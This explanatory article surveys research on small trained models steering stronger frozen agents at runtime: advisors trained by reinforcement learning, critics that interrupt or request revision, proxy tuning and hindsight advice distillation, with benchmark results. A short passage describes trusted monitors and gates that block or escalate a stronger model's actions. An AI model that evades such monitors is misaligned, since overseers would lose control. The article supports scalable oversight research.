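# Can a small trained model reliably steer a more capable agent while it runs?

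## What it means for a small model to steer a stronger one

A language model can influence another language model while the second one is working, without changing it. It can write advice, assign subtasks, comment on a draft, or stop an action before it takes effect. The steerer is the model that exerts the influence, the agent is the model that does the task, and runtime is the period when the agent carries out the task, as opposed to its earlier training. Researchers have also tried having a small, cheap model steer a larger and more capable one, the reverse of what one would expect. Companies care about this because they want to adapt models whose weights they cannot change. Safety researchers care because it is a small-scale version of scalable oversight, the problem of how weaker supervisors can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

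*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the advice a small model learned to write for a coding agent. The bug was in Tenacity, a Python library for retrying failed operations, where a property called "statistics" returned a stray entry when the user expected an empty dictionary. After reading the bug report, the small model advised the agent to look first at how the code implements the property and to search all the files for the word "statistics". The agent then made the repair. The paper's advisors are freely downloadable models such as Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, and its agents include Gemini 3 Pro, then among Google's strongest models. The agent can already do everything the advice suggests, so the important questions are whether the advice improves its work and how often such advice would mislead it.

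### Models, agents and training

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "7B" model has seven billion of them. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program running the model then uses those probabilities to pick the next token.

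Most users of a frontier model can't access its weights. They send text to a company's servers and get text back, so they can change the model's behavior only by changing what it reads. A model is called frozen when the method being discussed doesn't change its weights. Usually this is because the weights are inaccessible, but Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, gives two other reasons. Many teams may share one production agent, or checking a model again after every change may cost too much.

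An agent works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and receives an observation, such as the command's output. The observation joins the text that the agent reads before choosing its next action. Another model can therefore add its own words to that text at each turn, and an early mistake or piece of bad advice remains there for the rest of the task.

The agent's weights stay fixed, but the steerer is usually trained. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show a model example inputs with the outputs they want and adjust its weights to make those outputs more probable. For a steerer, this requires a person or a stronger model to write good advice for it to copy.

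Reinforcement learning does without the examples. The model tries several outputs, a scoring rule gives each a number called the reward, and training shifts the weights towards the outputs that scored well. Asawa and colleagues use a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each attempt with others on the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

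Suppose an advisor writes eight pieces of advice for one task, and the agent succeeds with two of them (reward 1) and fails with six (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +1.7 for each successful piece and about −0.6 for each failed one. Training then makes the advisor more likely to produce the successful advice and less likely to produce the failed advice. The reward depends only on how the agent performed after reading the advice, so the method needs no access to the agent's weights.

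### Ways to steer at runtime

The methods differ in how much the steerer has to see, and in whether the agent can carry on regardless.

| Way to steer | What the steerer must see | Can the agent ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The task; in long tasks, also the agent's recent actions and their results | Yes |
| Assignment of work | The task and a list of available models | Partly: a worker can stray from its instructions, but does not choose its subtask or its reading |
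| Changed word probabilities | The text so far; the program joining the models also needs the agent's token scores | No |
| Interruption | The agent's actions and results so far | A warning, yes; an undone action, no |
| Request to reconsider | The task and the agent's first answer | It must answer again, but can keep its answer |
| Blocking | The proposed action, with enough context to judge it | No, though it may try another route |

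Advice is the least forceful of these forms of steering. The small model, called an advisor, writes text that a program adds to the agent's prompt, and Koyluoglu describes the agent as "free to follow or ignore" it. Uptake is the extent to which the agent acts on the advice, and even good advice has little effect when uptake is low.

A coordinator that assigns work has more control. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to write plans of up to five steps for a group of mostly much larger models. Each step gives one of these models a subtask in ordinary language and lists which earlier answers it may read.

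A small model can steer a larger one without giving it any text to read, by changing the probabilities of its next token. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) ran a large model alongside two versions of a small one, one with extra training and one without. At every token, they added the difference between the small models' scores to the large model's scores. This shift always applies, but a modest shift won't change the choice of token when the large model strongly prefers one. The method needs the large model's scores, or at least the top five at each step, and the models must share a vocabulary. A later variant, in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), combines models byte by byte and uses a pair of 1B models to steer an 8B model from another family.

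Interruptions and requests to reconsider both come from a critic, a steerer that judges or comments on what the agent has already produced. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a critic with 0.6 billion parameters predicts, partway through a task, whether the agent will fail. When the predicted chance of failure is high enough, the system either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, or leaves the action in place and adds a warning. A request to reconsider comes after a full answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model answers again after seeing the comment.

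Before an agent carries out a proposed action, a gate allows it, blocks it, or escalates it to someone else for a decision. A trusted monitor can serve as a gate. This is a weaker model that checks a stronger model's actions and that its operators believe will not work against them.

Bad advice may lower a capable agent's performance even when the agent is free to ignore it. In the interruption experiments, an agent called MiniMax-M2.1 working alone succeeded on 64.0% of tasks from HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several facts combined. Undoing its actions lowered this to about 38%. Warnings, which it could have ignored, lowered it slightly further, to between 34.7% and 36.7%. Warnings can have this effect because they become part of what the agent reads.

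### Weak labels and strong advisors

Runtime steering has an older and better-known relative, weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weak model helps to train a strong one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label fresh examples, and then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They scored the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

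$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak performance}}$$

The share of the performance gap recovered is 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct labels. On standard language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% once the researchers added a training term that favours confident predictions. It recovered little of the gap on reward modelling, which involves predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

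Later work has improved on those figures. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a filter that learns which weak labels to trust brings the strong model close to the ceiling in several domains. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two people working for a week recovered at most 0.23 of the gap on a pair of small open models, while nine copies of Claude, working as researchers, raised this to 0.97. Their best method reached only 0.47 on coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, but the half-point gain was within the noise.

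In all of this work, the weak model is used only before the strong model starts on real tasks. The weak model's errors are spread over many labels, so the strong model may average some of them out, and developers can test the strong model before anyone relies on it. A runtime steerer's error affects the task in progress, and because a frozen agent learns nothing from the steering, the steerer has to be right again next time. A high PGR is therefore poor evidence that a weak model's remarks would help in the middle of a task. The two approaches can be combined, as when Jin and colleagues first use weak critiques at runtime and then train the strong model to behave as if it had received them.

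Common commercial practice is the reverse. According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), developers have converged on having a cheap model do the work and consult a stronger one at difficult points. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the larger Opus 4.6 as its advisor. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to decide when a cheaper Gemini model should consult a stronger one, and recovered 44–81% of the difference in success between the two at less than half the stronger model's cost. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the company's coding product ranks models by capability and requires an advisor to rank at or above the model it advises.

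It is fairly obvious why advice from a stronger model might help, and most of the argument is about price. A weaker advisor has to supply something the agent lacks, such as knowledge of a particular user's preferences, the conventions of one code repository, or the mistakes this agent tends to make. It is also less clear how much the agent should defer to a weaker advisor. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* offers developers a prompt that tells the agent to give the advice serious weight and to depart from it when a step fails or direct evidence contradicts it. That seems sensible with a stronger advisor, but the same wording may not suit a weaker one. Strong agents may also consult a weaker advisor too little. When Asawa and colleagues let frontier models choose when to consult their small advisor, the models rarely did.

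### Small and weaker are different claims

A model's size is its number of parameters, but whether it is weaker than the agent depends on the task. The capability gap measures this as the difference between the two models' scores when each works alone. A smaller model can be the more capable one. Liu and colleagues used a 7B model with extra training on code to steer a 70B model without it. On CodexEval, a test of writing short Python functions, steering raised the 70B model's score from 62.0% to 70.7%, but the 7B model scored 68.9% alone, so it was already more capable than the model it steered on this task.

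A small critic can also predict failure about as well as a larger one. Vasudev and colleagues compared critics by AUROC, the chance that a critic ranks a random failure above a random success (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). Their 0.6B critic reached 0.936 and the best of four 14B critics reached 0.927, apparently because there was too little varied training data for the larger model to benefit from its size.

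The cleaner evidence comes from pairs in which both models have a published score on the task itself. Jin and colleagues tested one such pair on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The weak model solved 40.0% at the first attempt and the strong model 71.7%. Although the steering model was much weaker, its critique raised the strong model's score to 75.0%, a gain of only two problems.

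### What "reliably" requires

An average gain on a benchmark is weak evidence that a steerer is reliable. Four tests together come closer to what a user would mean by the word.

The steered agent has to beat the same agent working alone on the same tasks, but some published comparisons use a different baseline. On a tax-calculation benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with the trained one. The trained advisor's gain is almost 25 points over the untrained advisor, but 12 points over the agent alone. The 12-point gain is the one that matters for deciding whether to use an advisor, because the rest of the larger gain only makes up for the harm the untrained advisor did.

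The steered agent also has to beat the same agent given an equal amount of extra computation. Steering often gives the agent a longer prompt or a second attempt, and either might help even if the advice is poor. Koyluoglu's 8B advisor raised a financial research agent from 52.9% to 56.6%, but the agent's own high-effort setting reached 56.0%. The advice therefore beat that setting by only 0.6 points, although it cost 37% less per query. The experiments of Jin and colleagues are harder to interpret because they match the number of attempts, but each critiqued attempt contains two answers from the strong model and each plain attempt only one. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, they also reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find them. When one correct attempt out of 16 was enough, the strong model scored 77.8% without critiques, 90.8% with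 ordinary ones and 88.0% with these bad ones, so most of the gain seems to come from answering twice.

The rate of harm has to be known. Vasudev and colleagues split the effect of an intervention into a recovery rate *r*, the share of tasks the agent would have failed that now succeed, and a disruption rate *d*, the share it would have completed that now fail. If the agent alone fails a fraction *p* of tasks, the change in its success rate is

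$$\Delta = p\,r - (1 - p)\,d$$

If the agent alone fails 30 of 100 tasks, a steerer with *r* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1 rescues 12 of those and spoils 7 of the other 70, a net gain of 5. Another steerer might rescue 5 and spoil none. Both would raise the benchmark score from 70 to 75, but the first makes the agent fail 7 tasks it would have completed alone. Agents also vary from one run to the next, so some tasks would change from success to failure even without a steerer. Measured values of *r* and *d* therefore include some chance variation unless the experimenters also run the unsteered agent twice.

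The benefit has to hold for agents and tasks outside the training set. Using a steerer with an agent other than the one it trained with is called transfer, and results so far are uneven. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor for translating Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. It raised GPT-4o mini from 33.1 to 45.8 on a measure of overlap with a correct translation, but raised GPT-5 only from 46.2 to 47.8, because most of its advice duplicated what GPT-5 had already learned. Even at its best setting for each agent, the critic of Vasudev and colleagues left one agent's success rate on HotPotQA unchanged and lowered another's by about 26 points. The researchers therefore recommend testing such a critic on 50 tasks with the intended agent before deploying it.

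## Advice from a small model trained by reinforcement learning

Good training examples for an advisor are hard to write because advice that helps one agent may be redundant for another. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples. The main study of this approach is Advisor Models, by Asawa and colleagues. The paper has three versions, and the third considerably changes some of the earlier results.

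Two earlier methods also trained a small model to write text for a large one with fixed weights. *Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) used supervised learning and then reinforcement learning to train the small model to write a tailored prompt for each input, according to a summary in *ExecTune* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026). *Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small controller to break a complex task into intermediate steps for the large model. As in Advisor Models later, the large model is treated as the small model's environment, so the small model acts by writing text and then observes the large model's response.

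### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The advisor reads a task and writes several different pieces of advice for it.
2. A program adds each piece to the agent's prompt, and the frozen agent attempts the task once with each.
3. A scoring rule gives every attempt a reward.
4. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the advisor's weights.

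GRPO applies each attempt's advantage to every token of the advice. Standard GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes drift from the original model. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the advisor learns nothing from that task.

The reward is a noisy measure of the advice's quality, because an agent's success depends partly on luck. Suppose one piece of advice gives the agent a 70% chance of success and another gives it 60%. If the agent tries each once, the better advice scores higher 28% of the time, the worse advice scores higher 18% of the time, and the rest are ties. Averaging over several attempts with each piece of advice would reduce the noise, but Asawa and colleagues found this too expensive, since each attempt is another call to the agent. Instead, they made repeated passes through the training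 tasks, 20 for translation and 40 for taxes.

### When the advisor gives its advice

In the two-step form, the advisor sees only the task, and the agent answers once after reading the advice. In the three-step form, the agent makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the agent revises. The advisor's job as a critic is easier because it can check an existing answer. Asawa and colleagues found that advisors learned the tax task better in the three-step form. This form requires twice as many calls to the agent after training, although during training the researchers could generate the first attempts once and reuse them.

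Long tasks need a multi-turn version, in which the advisor gives advice repeatedly as the agent works. In the coding experiments, the advisor writes advice, the agent takes five actions, and the advisor reads those actions and their results before writing again. Having the agent take more actions between rounds of advice speeds up training but gives the advisor fewer chances to influence the agent.

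With a weaker advisor, it seems safer to insert advice automatically than to wait for the agent to request it. In theory, requests would be most efficient, since the agent would ask only when it was stuck, but frontier agents tend not to ask, as mentioned earlier. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to the agents' fixed weights. Training could improve the advice but couldn't make the agent more likely to request it.

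### Tax calculations

The tax problems come from RuleArena, a benchmark of tasks with complicated rules. Each prompt describes a person's age, income, investments and filing status and includes the full filing instructions. The agent must calculate the exact tax owed or refund due, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The advisor was Qwen3 8B. The first version of the paper used 75 problems for training and 25 for testing. The third version's percentages are all multiples of 0.8, which is consistent with 25 test problems attempted five times each.

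The trained advisor raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 12 points on 25 problems, which is equivalent to three problems. GPT-5.2 rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, equivalent to between four and five problems. With so few problems, neither gain is a precise estimate.

With the untrained advisor, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 64.8% to 52.0%. By the formula for recovery and disruption, the advice must have caused failures in at least about a fifth of the attempts that would have succeeded (12.8 points out of 64.8). The share is larger if the advice also rescued some attempts that would have failed.

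The same reasoning shows that the trained advisor rescued at least 34% of the failures, but it gives no upper limit on how many successes the advisor spoiled. An advisor that spoiled 10% of successes would score the same 76.8% if it rescued just over half of the failures.

In the three-step form, the advised agent gets two attempts and the agent alone gets one, so the extra attempt itself might raise the score. The untrained advisor provides a partial control. The agent also got a second attempt with that advisor, and its score fell, so a second attempt doesn't automatically help. A stricter control would have the agent check its own answer without advice.

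The reported gain on tax tasks has changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, GPT-4.1 mini rose from 56% to 72% according to the results table, but to 64% according to the introduction. Asawa and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports a 71% improvement for GPT-5. The third version reports a relative improvement of 27%, or 18.4 percentage points, for GPT-5.2. The advisor helps in every version, but the 71% figure is out of date.

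Qwen3 8B is a small model, but it is unclear whether it is weaker than these agents at tax calculations, because the researchers compare the advised agent with the agent alone and not with the advisor alone.

### Translating Kalamang

In the translation task, the prompt contains a passage in Kalamang and sample translations of similar words and phrases, all from one book. The score, chrF, measures from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with the correct one. The first version of the paper used 200 training examples and 50 test examples. The advisor, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, helped GPT-4o mini far more than GPT-5.

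Asawa and colleagues also tested the small model, Qwen2.5 7B, as an agent on this task. It scored 31.2 alone, slightly below GPT-4o mini's 33.1 and well below GPT-5's 46.2. The large gain therefore came from an advisor and agent of nearly equal ability.

When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to translate directly, it scored 42.4, well above GPT-4o mini alone. An advisor is rewarded for the agent's score, not for translating, but it can include a complete translation in its advice. Something like this seems to have happened, since the first version of the paper reports that on the reasoning tasks, including this one, the agent often copied the advisor's output word for word.

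The advised agents' scores fit that explanation. Alone, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 scored between 33.1 and 46.2. With the advisor, all three scored between 45.1 and 47.8, as one would expect if they were largely adopting the same translations. If so, the small model is doing much of the task, and the result is weaker evidence that it can guide an agent through work it couldn't do itself.

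The researchers also compared advice with training the agent directly, which is possible only when its weights are available. A Qwen2.5 3B advisor raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 31.2 to 39.0, about 70% of the gain from training the 7B model directly. Scores for both methods were still rising when training stopped. The choice of advisor seems to matter less. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different model family, lowered GPT-4o mini's score slightly before training, from 33.2 to 32.6, but raised it to 42.5 after training.

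### Fewer steps in coding

The coding experiments mainly test whether advice can make an agent faster. The researchers built problems around the Tenacity library, ran Gemini 2.5 Flash alone five times on each candidate for the training set, and dropped those it never solved. They then trained a small open-weight advisor with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the issue is unresolved} \\ 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{40 - \text{steps}}{40} & \text{if it is resolved} \end{cases}$$

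A fix in 10 steps earns 0.875 and a fix in 30 steps earns 0.625. After 40 steps, the program stops the agent and counts the attempt as a failure.

With advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 19.1 steps to 14.4, a cut of 24.6%. The conference abstract gives that percentage for Gemini 3 Pro, but that model's figures, 31.7 steps alone and 26.3 with advice, give a cut of about 17%. GPT-5, which already took few steps, went from 8.1 to 7.1 and resolved slightly more issues with advice (79.6%) than without (78.4%).

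The reward for a resolved issue is about 0.76 at 19.1 steps and 0.82 at 14.4 steps. An advisor that produced this speed-up could therefore make the agent fail about 7% of the issues it would otherwise have resolved and still earn the same average reward. The choice of training problems also gave the advisor little opportunity to learn how to help an agent fix a bug it can't fix alone.

Training made the advice much shorter. In the Tenacity example described earlier, the untrained advisor responded to the bug report with a four-part plan, sample code for a repair and code to check it. The trained advisor gave a single search command, which was probably more useful than a guess at the solution because the agent could write the repair itself.

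*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) provides separate evidence that small trained critics can help coding agents. It reports that they raised the resolve rates of six agents by 5.6% to 16.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues. The critics learned from examples and from preferences between pairs of critiques, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher. One of them, *Qwen3 8B Critic SFT*, was trained on critiques Opus 4.6 wrote about two agents' work. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the judgement of the stronger model that taught the critics.

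### Learning what a user wants

The clearest successes are in personalization, where the advisor can learn facts that the agent has no way of knowing. In one task, the agent writes book, film and television reviews for five named users, each with an unstated preference for a certain length between 10 and 1,000 words. There were 450 prompts for training and 50 for testing. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{|\text{actual length} - \text{preferred length}|}{\text{preferred length}}}$$

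One user, Matei, prefers 10-word reviews. When asked for advice on a review of *Frankenstein*, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B advisor made up a preference for detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words. A 550-word review would get a reward of about 0.02. After training, the advisor recommended 8 to 10 words and gave an example: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." This 11-word example would get a reward of 0.91. It is also a complete review, so GPT-4o mini had little left to write.

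The average reward reached 0.94, compared with about 0.47 for GPT-4o mini without a trained advisor. When users preferred a certain reading level, the reviews matched it 99.6% of the time. The third task was to write worked solutions to mathematics problems, with 400 problems for training and 100 for testing. Students differed in whether they liked questions addressed to the reader and whether they liked several methods. The reward on this task was 0.948.

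GEPA, a prompt optimizer that searches for one fixed set of instructions, did little or no better than the unadvised agent on these tasks. The advisor also beat a prompt that listed every user's exact preference, because the agent still had to find the right entry in the list and follow it. The difference was larger with 100 users, where the agent scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with the full list and 0.85 with an advisor. It would be useful to also test a program that looks up the user's name and inserts only that person's preference. Someone would have to supply the preferences for that program, whereas the advisor learned them from rewards.

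The advisor's instructions helped by telling it to think about length. Without that hint, the reward was only 0.749 after five passes through the training data, although it caught up after 20. The test prompts were new but the users were the same as in training, so the results show that the advisor learned those users' preferences but not whether it could work out a new user's.

Asawa and colleagues assume that GPT-4o mini writes better reviews than the 7B advisor. If so, the advisor is worse at the overall task but better at supplying the one fact that determines the reward. This is the most favorable case for steering by a small model, because the agent needs only a short piece of information that is easy to act on.

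### Moving an advisor to another agent

An advisor writes its advice in ordinary language, so in principle any agent can use it. Developers can therefore save money by training the advisor with a cheap agent and then using it with an expensive one. Asawa and colleagues tested several such transfers.

| Task and measure | Agent | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini (used in training) | 64.8 | 76.8 |
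| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini (used in training) | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Coding, average steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (used in training) | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Review length, reward | GPT-4o mini (used in training) | about 0.47 | 0.94 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.836 |

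Every agent in the table improved, including those from other companies. The agent used in training usually gained most, which the researchers attribute to the advisor having tailored its advice to that agent. For example, GPT-5 followed users' preferences about length and worked solutions less exactly than GPT-4o mini did. The exception was taxes, where the stronger agent gained more. The table gives only averages, so an advisor that transfers well by this measure could still disrupt different tasks for each new agent.

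In related work, *RLPE* (2026) trains an advisor to read a batch of an agent's past attempts, each marked right or wrong, and write a prompt for the task. Its prompts also improved agents six times larger than the one used in training and agents from other model families. The advisor doesn't have to run on every query, but a fixed prompt can't give the input-specific advice that the review-writing task required.

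### When advice adds nothing and when it does harm

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, advice from Qwen2.5 7B did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's score, even after 20 passes through the training data. In the first version of the paper, a three-step advisor raised the score only from 62% to 65%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that an advisor must have something to learn that the agent doesn't already know, and that these models have had so much training in mathematics that little is left to learn.

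The advisor on MATH-500 did no measurable harm either, nor did advisors trained for other tasks. When the advisors for review length and worked solutions advised GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, accuracy stayed essentially the same as without advice. The researchers also found no drop when a review-length advisor accompanied a GPT-5-family agent on mathematics, Kalamang and a coding test. They had expected the stronger agents to be better at ignoring irrelevant advice.

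This is reassuring only about advisors deployed on the wrong task. Their advice may be harmless because it is easy to disregard, as with advice about the length of a review in the middle of a mathematics problem. The untrained tax advisor did harm by commenting on the very calculation the agent was working on, and such comments are much harder to dismiss. In practice, an advisor is more likely to be wrong about the right task than to be deployed on the wrong one.

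A small model's advice can help even if the model hasn't been trained to give it. Lingam and colleagues used the very small Qwen3 1.7B, without training it, to write strategies for Claude 3.5 Haiku on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The agent's score rose from 70.89% to 73.46%, but showing it three similar solved problems worked better, at 75.97%.

### Training against copying and harm

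After training by Lingam and colleagues' own method, the same pair reached 93.56%. In the first stage, a strong model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes strategies, and the small model learns to imitate those with which the agent succeeds. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a reward designed to discourage both copying and harm. For a strategy in the required format, it is

$$\tilde{R} = R + \beta + \gamma J - \kappa \max(0,\; R_{\text{alone}} - R)$$

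*R* is the agent's reward with the strategy, and *R*<sub>alone</sub> is its reward without one. *J* is a rating of the strategy by another model, which also checks that the strategy doesn't give away the final answer. The constant β is a small bonus for the correct format, γ sets the weight of the rating, and κ sets the weight of the penalty for harm. A strategy in the wrong format earns nothing.

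Advisor Models gives a failed tax calculation a reward of 0 whether or not the agent would have got it right alone. Lingam and colleagues' reward subtracts an extra κ if the strategy caused the failure. To calculate this penalty, developers have to know how the agent performs on each training task without advice, and they would need the same information to measure a disruption rate. The method's first stage passes on strategies from a much stronger model, so the method isn't a pure test of what a small model can discover for itself.

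In long tasks, it is also hard to tell which piece of advice was at fault. If an agent fails after 20 pieces of advice, GRPO makes all 20 less probable, even if 19 were good. In *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a separate model reviews imperfect attempts and proposes corrections at particular points. In their example, an agent searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. The reviewing model might suggest looking up the identifier, which would fix the failure, but also searching for flights in more detail, which would change nothing.

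Learning from the redundant correction can make the advisor worse, because the same weights produce its advice in every situation. Agrawal and colleagues show this with a simplified advisor that chooses between two pieces of advice. In some situations advice 1 works better, and the corrections there favour it by 80% to 20%. In other situations the choice makes no difference, and the corrections are neutral, at 50% each. If *p* is the probability of giving advice 1, learning from corrections alone brings the advisor to the point where

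$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (1-\omega)\ln 4 + \omega \ln 1$$

and ω is the share of neutral corrections. With ω at one half, the advisor gives the better advice 67% of the time. With ω at one fifth, it does so 75% of the time. As the advisor improves, the failures it can prevent become rarer, so neutral corrections make up more of what remains and hold back further progress.

The researchers therefore filter the corrections. The advisor calculates how probable the agent's recorded response is with and without the advice in the prompt. If the difference is too small, they exclude the correction from training. They set the threshold by measuring how much unrelated advice from other tasks changes the probability. The test uses only the advisor's prediction of the agent's behaviour, but it requires no extra runs of the agent. Corrections at points where the advisor gave no advice are exempt because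 there is no advice to compare.

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to advise Gemini and Claude agents. On BFCL-v3, a test of software tool use, the agents scored 4.2 to 6.4 points higher with these advisors than with advisors trained by GRPO alone. Across this test and a second one, learning from filtered corrections also beat learning from an equal number of randomly chosen ones by 2.5 to 4.9 points, so the filter itself seems to help. On kinds of task absent from the training, the advised agents scored an average of 2.7 to 3.6 points higher than the same agents alone.

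Two features of the design may limit the harm from bad advice. The advisor can withhold advice before any of the agent's responses, and any advice it gives appears in the prompt for only one response and does not enter the agent's permanent history.

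## Advice learned from the stronger agent's past failures

An advisor trained only by reward, as in Advisor Models, needs a run of the agent for every piece of advice it tries. This is practical for tax questions, but a financial research agent may take four minutes and cost about a dollar per query. Hindsight structured advice distillation (HSAD), which Koyluoglu introduced in October 2026, uses the fact that it is often easy to see after a run what would have helped. Developers run the agent on questions with known answers, work out what advice would have improved each result, and train a small model to write such advice before a run.

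One question in the finance test asks for Colgate-Palmolive's quarterly revenue by region and product category. The company reports sales by product category only as percentages. Without advice, the agent filled many cells with its own estimates and met 36% of the grading criteria. Among other things, the advisor told the agent to say so when a company doesn't disclose a figure, and the agent then met 90%. The agent already had the tools and general knowledge for the task, but it didn't know how an analyst would want it to handle missing figures.

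### From failures to advice in five stages

HSAD begins by having a strong language model write a short note on what went wrong in each of the agent's failed attempts, without giving it any categories to choose from. The developers then group the notes into two fixed lists. One list holds a few overall strategies, such as taking figures from the tables in company filings, plus a default strategy that adds nothing to the prompt. The other holds directives, which are narrower fixes such as covering every company named in the question. The finance version has four strategies and 103 directives.

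In the second stage, the developers run the agent on every training question under every strategy, grade the answers and record which strategy won.

A teacher, made up of a language model and fixed rules, then writes the advice that would have helped most. The model is given the correct answer and all the agent's attempts, and picks suitable directives from the list. Because the directives are general and were written beforehand, the model can't put the answer into the advice. The rules fill in anything a program can read directly from the runs, such as the length of the winning answer. Koyluoglu first had the model estimate this length on a set of expert writing tasks, but its estimate matched the winning answer in only 149 of 450 cases.

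The fourth stage trains the advisor by supervised fine-tuning to produce the teacher's advice from the question alone. Koyluoglu kept the version that most improved the agent's score on separate validation questions, which isn't necessarily the one that best imitates the teacher. Three extra passes through the finance data made the advisor agree with the teacher slightly more often, but the agent's score on essential criteria fell from 69.2% to 65.9%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since there were only 100 validation questions.

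At runtime, a program turns the advisor's choices into sentences and appends them to the agent's prompt. In the finance version, the appended text includes a note that the guidance is advisory and that the agent may search more widely. The advisor makes these choices only once, before the agent starts, so it can't react to an error message or an empty search result.

### Why ties go to "change nothing"

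Several strategies often earn the same score on a question. If the default is among them, HSAD normally records the default as the winner. Recording a different strategy would train the advisor to intervene when it doesn't help, and needless advice can disrupt a task. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Koyluoglu tried giving ties to the strategy that took the fewest turns. This moved 602 of about 6,200 training examples away from the default, and the resulting advisor performed worse.

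The finance advisor is an exception. An early version combined quality, cost and speed into one score and gave ties to the default, which won 51% of the training questions. The final version compares strategies on essential criteria first, then on all criteria, then on cost and finally on speed. A strategy that gives an equally good answer for less money is arguably an improvement on doing nothing. Few ties remain after all four comparisons, and no strategy won more than 31% of the questions. The agent met 59.9% of essential criteria with this advisor and at most 57.6% with advisors trained on the earlier labels. The scoring formula and the treatment of ties changed together, so it's hard to say which change mattered.

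### A small advisor for a leading research agent

The main test uses the benchmark from *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026). Finance professionals wrote its 220 research questions and 11,543 yes-or-no grading criteria, and three AI models vote on whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is the share of criteria met, averaged over the questions. The agent, a commercial product of Samaya AI, already led the benchmark. The advisor, based on Qwen3 8B, raised its score by the 3.7 points mentioned earlier.

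| System | Criteria met | Cost per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaya's agent alone | 52.9% | $0.93 | 214 s |
| The same agent with the 8B advisor | 56.6% | $1.14 | 257 s |
| The same agent at high effort | 56.0% | $1.81 | 278 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with open-source finance tools | 55.9% | $6.89 | 268 s |

Koyluoglu describes the agent's underlying model as a large frontier model, so this is a case of a small model steering a large one. There is no score for the 8B model alone, but it very likely could not do this research nearly as well.

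The cost column excludes the cost of creating the advisor. Running four strategies on 1,819 training questions takes 7,276 runs, or roughly $7,000 at a dollar each. The advised agent saves 67 cents per query compared with the high-effort setting, so recovering that cost would take about 11,000 queries. A small team might take much longer to reach that number than a company with many users.

Koyluoglu ran each system once, so the advised agent's small lead over the high-effort setting may be due to chance.

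### How much of the gain needs an advisor

To find out which parts of the advice mattered, Koyluoglu gave the agent the teacher's own advice on the 100 validation questions and removed one part at a time. The agent met 63.0% of essential criteria without advice and 69.3% with all of it. Removing the directives erased the whole gain, bringing the score down to 62.6%. Removing the suggested data sources lowered the score by 4.4 points, and removing any other part lowered it by at most 3.0 points.

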